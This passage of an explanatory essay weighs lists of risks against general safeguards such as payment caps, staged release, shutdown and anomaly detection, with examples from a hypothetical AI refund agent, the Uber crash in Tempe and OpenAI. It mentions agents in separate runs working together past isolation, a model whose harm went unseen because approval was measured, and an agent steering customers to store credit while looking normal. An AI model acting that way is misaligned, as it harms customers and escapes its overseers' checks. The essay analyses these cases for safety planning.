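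The comparison was also a way to check for underrated risks. The contractors gave the same severity rating to 23 of their 35 shared hazards. They differed by one level on seven, by two levels on three, and by three levels on two, which one contractor called negligible and the other catastrophic. Most of the gaps came from differences in design, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials. Even so, a three-level gap is a good reason to look at a hazard again before deciding how much to test.

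Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many defects remain in a document and decide whether to inspect it again. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999) examined this use with teams of two, the smallest possible size, in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*. Much of the early research used documents with a known number of defects, but Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, used requirements documents containing real mistakes from a student project. The method has a known tendency to give extreme results. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that estimates that are much too high waste effort and ones that are much too low let defects through.

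A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep searching, but a low one does little to justify stopping. The refund teams would learn more if one of them included warehouse staff and if both recorded which areas they had not examined. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, an early Danish study, Taylor likewise argues that analysts should know which types of hazard they have not investigated.

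### Safeguards that work without naming the harm

Some safeguards can limit the damage from a risk that isn't on any list, but they still depend on assumptions about what the danger will be like.

| Safeguard | Example for the refund agent | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The agent can pay out no more than $10,000 a day in total | The harm comes through something the shop has limited |
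| Staged release | One customer in 100 uses the agent for the first week | The harm appears early, in something the shop measures |
| Reversible actions | Payments wait a day before they leave the account | Someone notices the mistake within a day |
| Shutdown | A manager can stop the agent at any time | Someone has a reason to stop it, and stopping is safe |
| Anomaly detection | An alarm sounds when the day's figures look unusual | The harm looks unusual, and ordinary days are harmless |

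A daily limit works even against tricks that nobody has imagined, because it caps the total that the agent can pay out in a day. The existing limit of $50 a payment doesn't cap the total, because people can repeat a trick. Neither limit would prevent the agent from reading out a customer's address. To prevent that, the shop would have to restrict which records the agent can see, and it would do so only if someone had thought about privacy. OpenAI's isolation of its test agents had a similar weakness, because it was designed without considering that agents in separate runs might work together.

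A staged release is unlikely to reveal rare harms. If the shop handles a million conversations a year and starts with one customer in 100, the agent will have about 190 conversations in the first week. If it does something terrible once in 100,000 conversations, the chance of seeing it that week is about 0.2 percent. Starting with a small group limits how many people are exposed, but the shop might then expand the release because it saw no harm in the first week. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o had a different problem. The harmful behaviour was present during the trial, but OpenAI measured approval instead.

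Reversing a change may not undo its effects. OpenAI could restore the old model within about a day, but it couldn't undo decisions that people had already made on the new one's advice. People also need time to shut a system down. In Tempe, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB thinks would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The refund agent can safely stop because customers can wait for a clerk, but a system that controls a diabetic patient's insulin can't, so it needs a safe state to fall back on.

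Few of these safeguards still work once people can download a model. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper estimates that retraining a downloaded model to remove its safeguards or strengthen its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most.

Anomaly detection might have helped in Tempe. The software changed its label for the same object at least six times in under five seconds. A rule that slowed the car whenever the software kept changing its label for an object ahead would have worked without anyone having listed jaywalkers as a risk. It would also have produced false alarms, the problem that had led Uber to delay hard braking. False alarms can be dangerous, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by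 then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency braking was a general safeguard in the sense that it did not depend on Uber's list of hazards. But safeguards of this kind often depend on someone else having identified the risks, and this one worked on pedestrians and cyclists because Volvo had designed it to detect them.

Uber had a practical reason for each protection it gave up. It switched off the Volvo system because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. It removed the second operator because a new tablet had made the job simpler, and it limited hard braking to avoid false alarms. These decisions left one easily distracted person as the main protection against software errors. The NTSB points out that the effect of removing one layer of protection depends on which others remain. A company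 therefore needs a list of its safeguards that notes what would be left if it removed any of them, even though general safeguards may not require a list of harms.

### Dividing the effort

Each new risk costs more to find as the list grows. Suppose each refund team costs $12,000. The first team finds 30 risks, at $400 each. The second adds six, at $2,000 each. A third team as good as the second would find about 60 percent of the remaining four, at around $5,000 each. A programmer could probably add the daily payment limit in an afternoon, and it would protect against any missing risk that could lose a lot of money. After two teams, the limit is a much better buy than a third team of the same kind. A team of warehouse staff might still be worth paying for, because it could find risks that the first two could not see.

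More testing helps little when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a single test result can change what someone should believe. Suppose a model is either safe or gives dangerous help in 1 percent of conversations. A run of 300 conversations without a failure is about 20 times as likely if the model is safe, so it is strong evidence of safety. If the dangerous version fails only once in a million conversations, the same run is almost equally likely from either model and is practically no evidence. Kaur examined eight sets of evaluations and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For these rare harms, a limit on what the model can do has the advantage of not depending on seeing the failure first.

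However, general safeguards can't replace identification. Ziosi and colleagues note that many safeguards for frontier AI are recent, and that some have no sustained record in real use, so nobody can be as confident in them as in a car's brakes. Safeguards can also inconvenience honest customers, who have to wait when the refund agent reaches its daily limit. And some harms get past all of them. If the agent persuades customers to accept store credit when they are owed cash, it stays within its permissions and its figures look normal. Nobody has a reason to shut it down, and the shop will find the problem only if someone thinks to look for it.

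In Tempe and at OpenAI, people inside the company already knew about the risk. The best first step is therefore to collect what operators and testers already know and what incident reports already contain, which takes less work than a new search or a new safeguard. The team should then limit the worst losses before the system serves its first real customer. Further searching can help the team decide when to relax those limits. If two teams' lists suggest that 20 risks are missing, the shop should keep the daily limit low. It could raise the limit in small steps as new and different teams stop finding anything serious, while keeping the total below what it could afford to lose to a trick that none of them had imagined.
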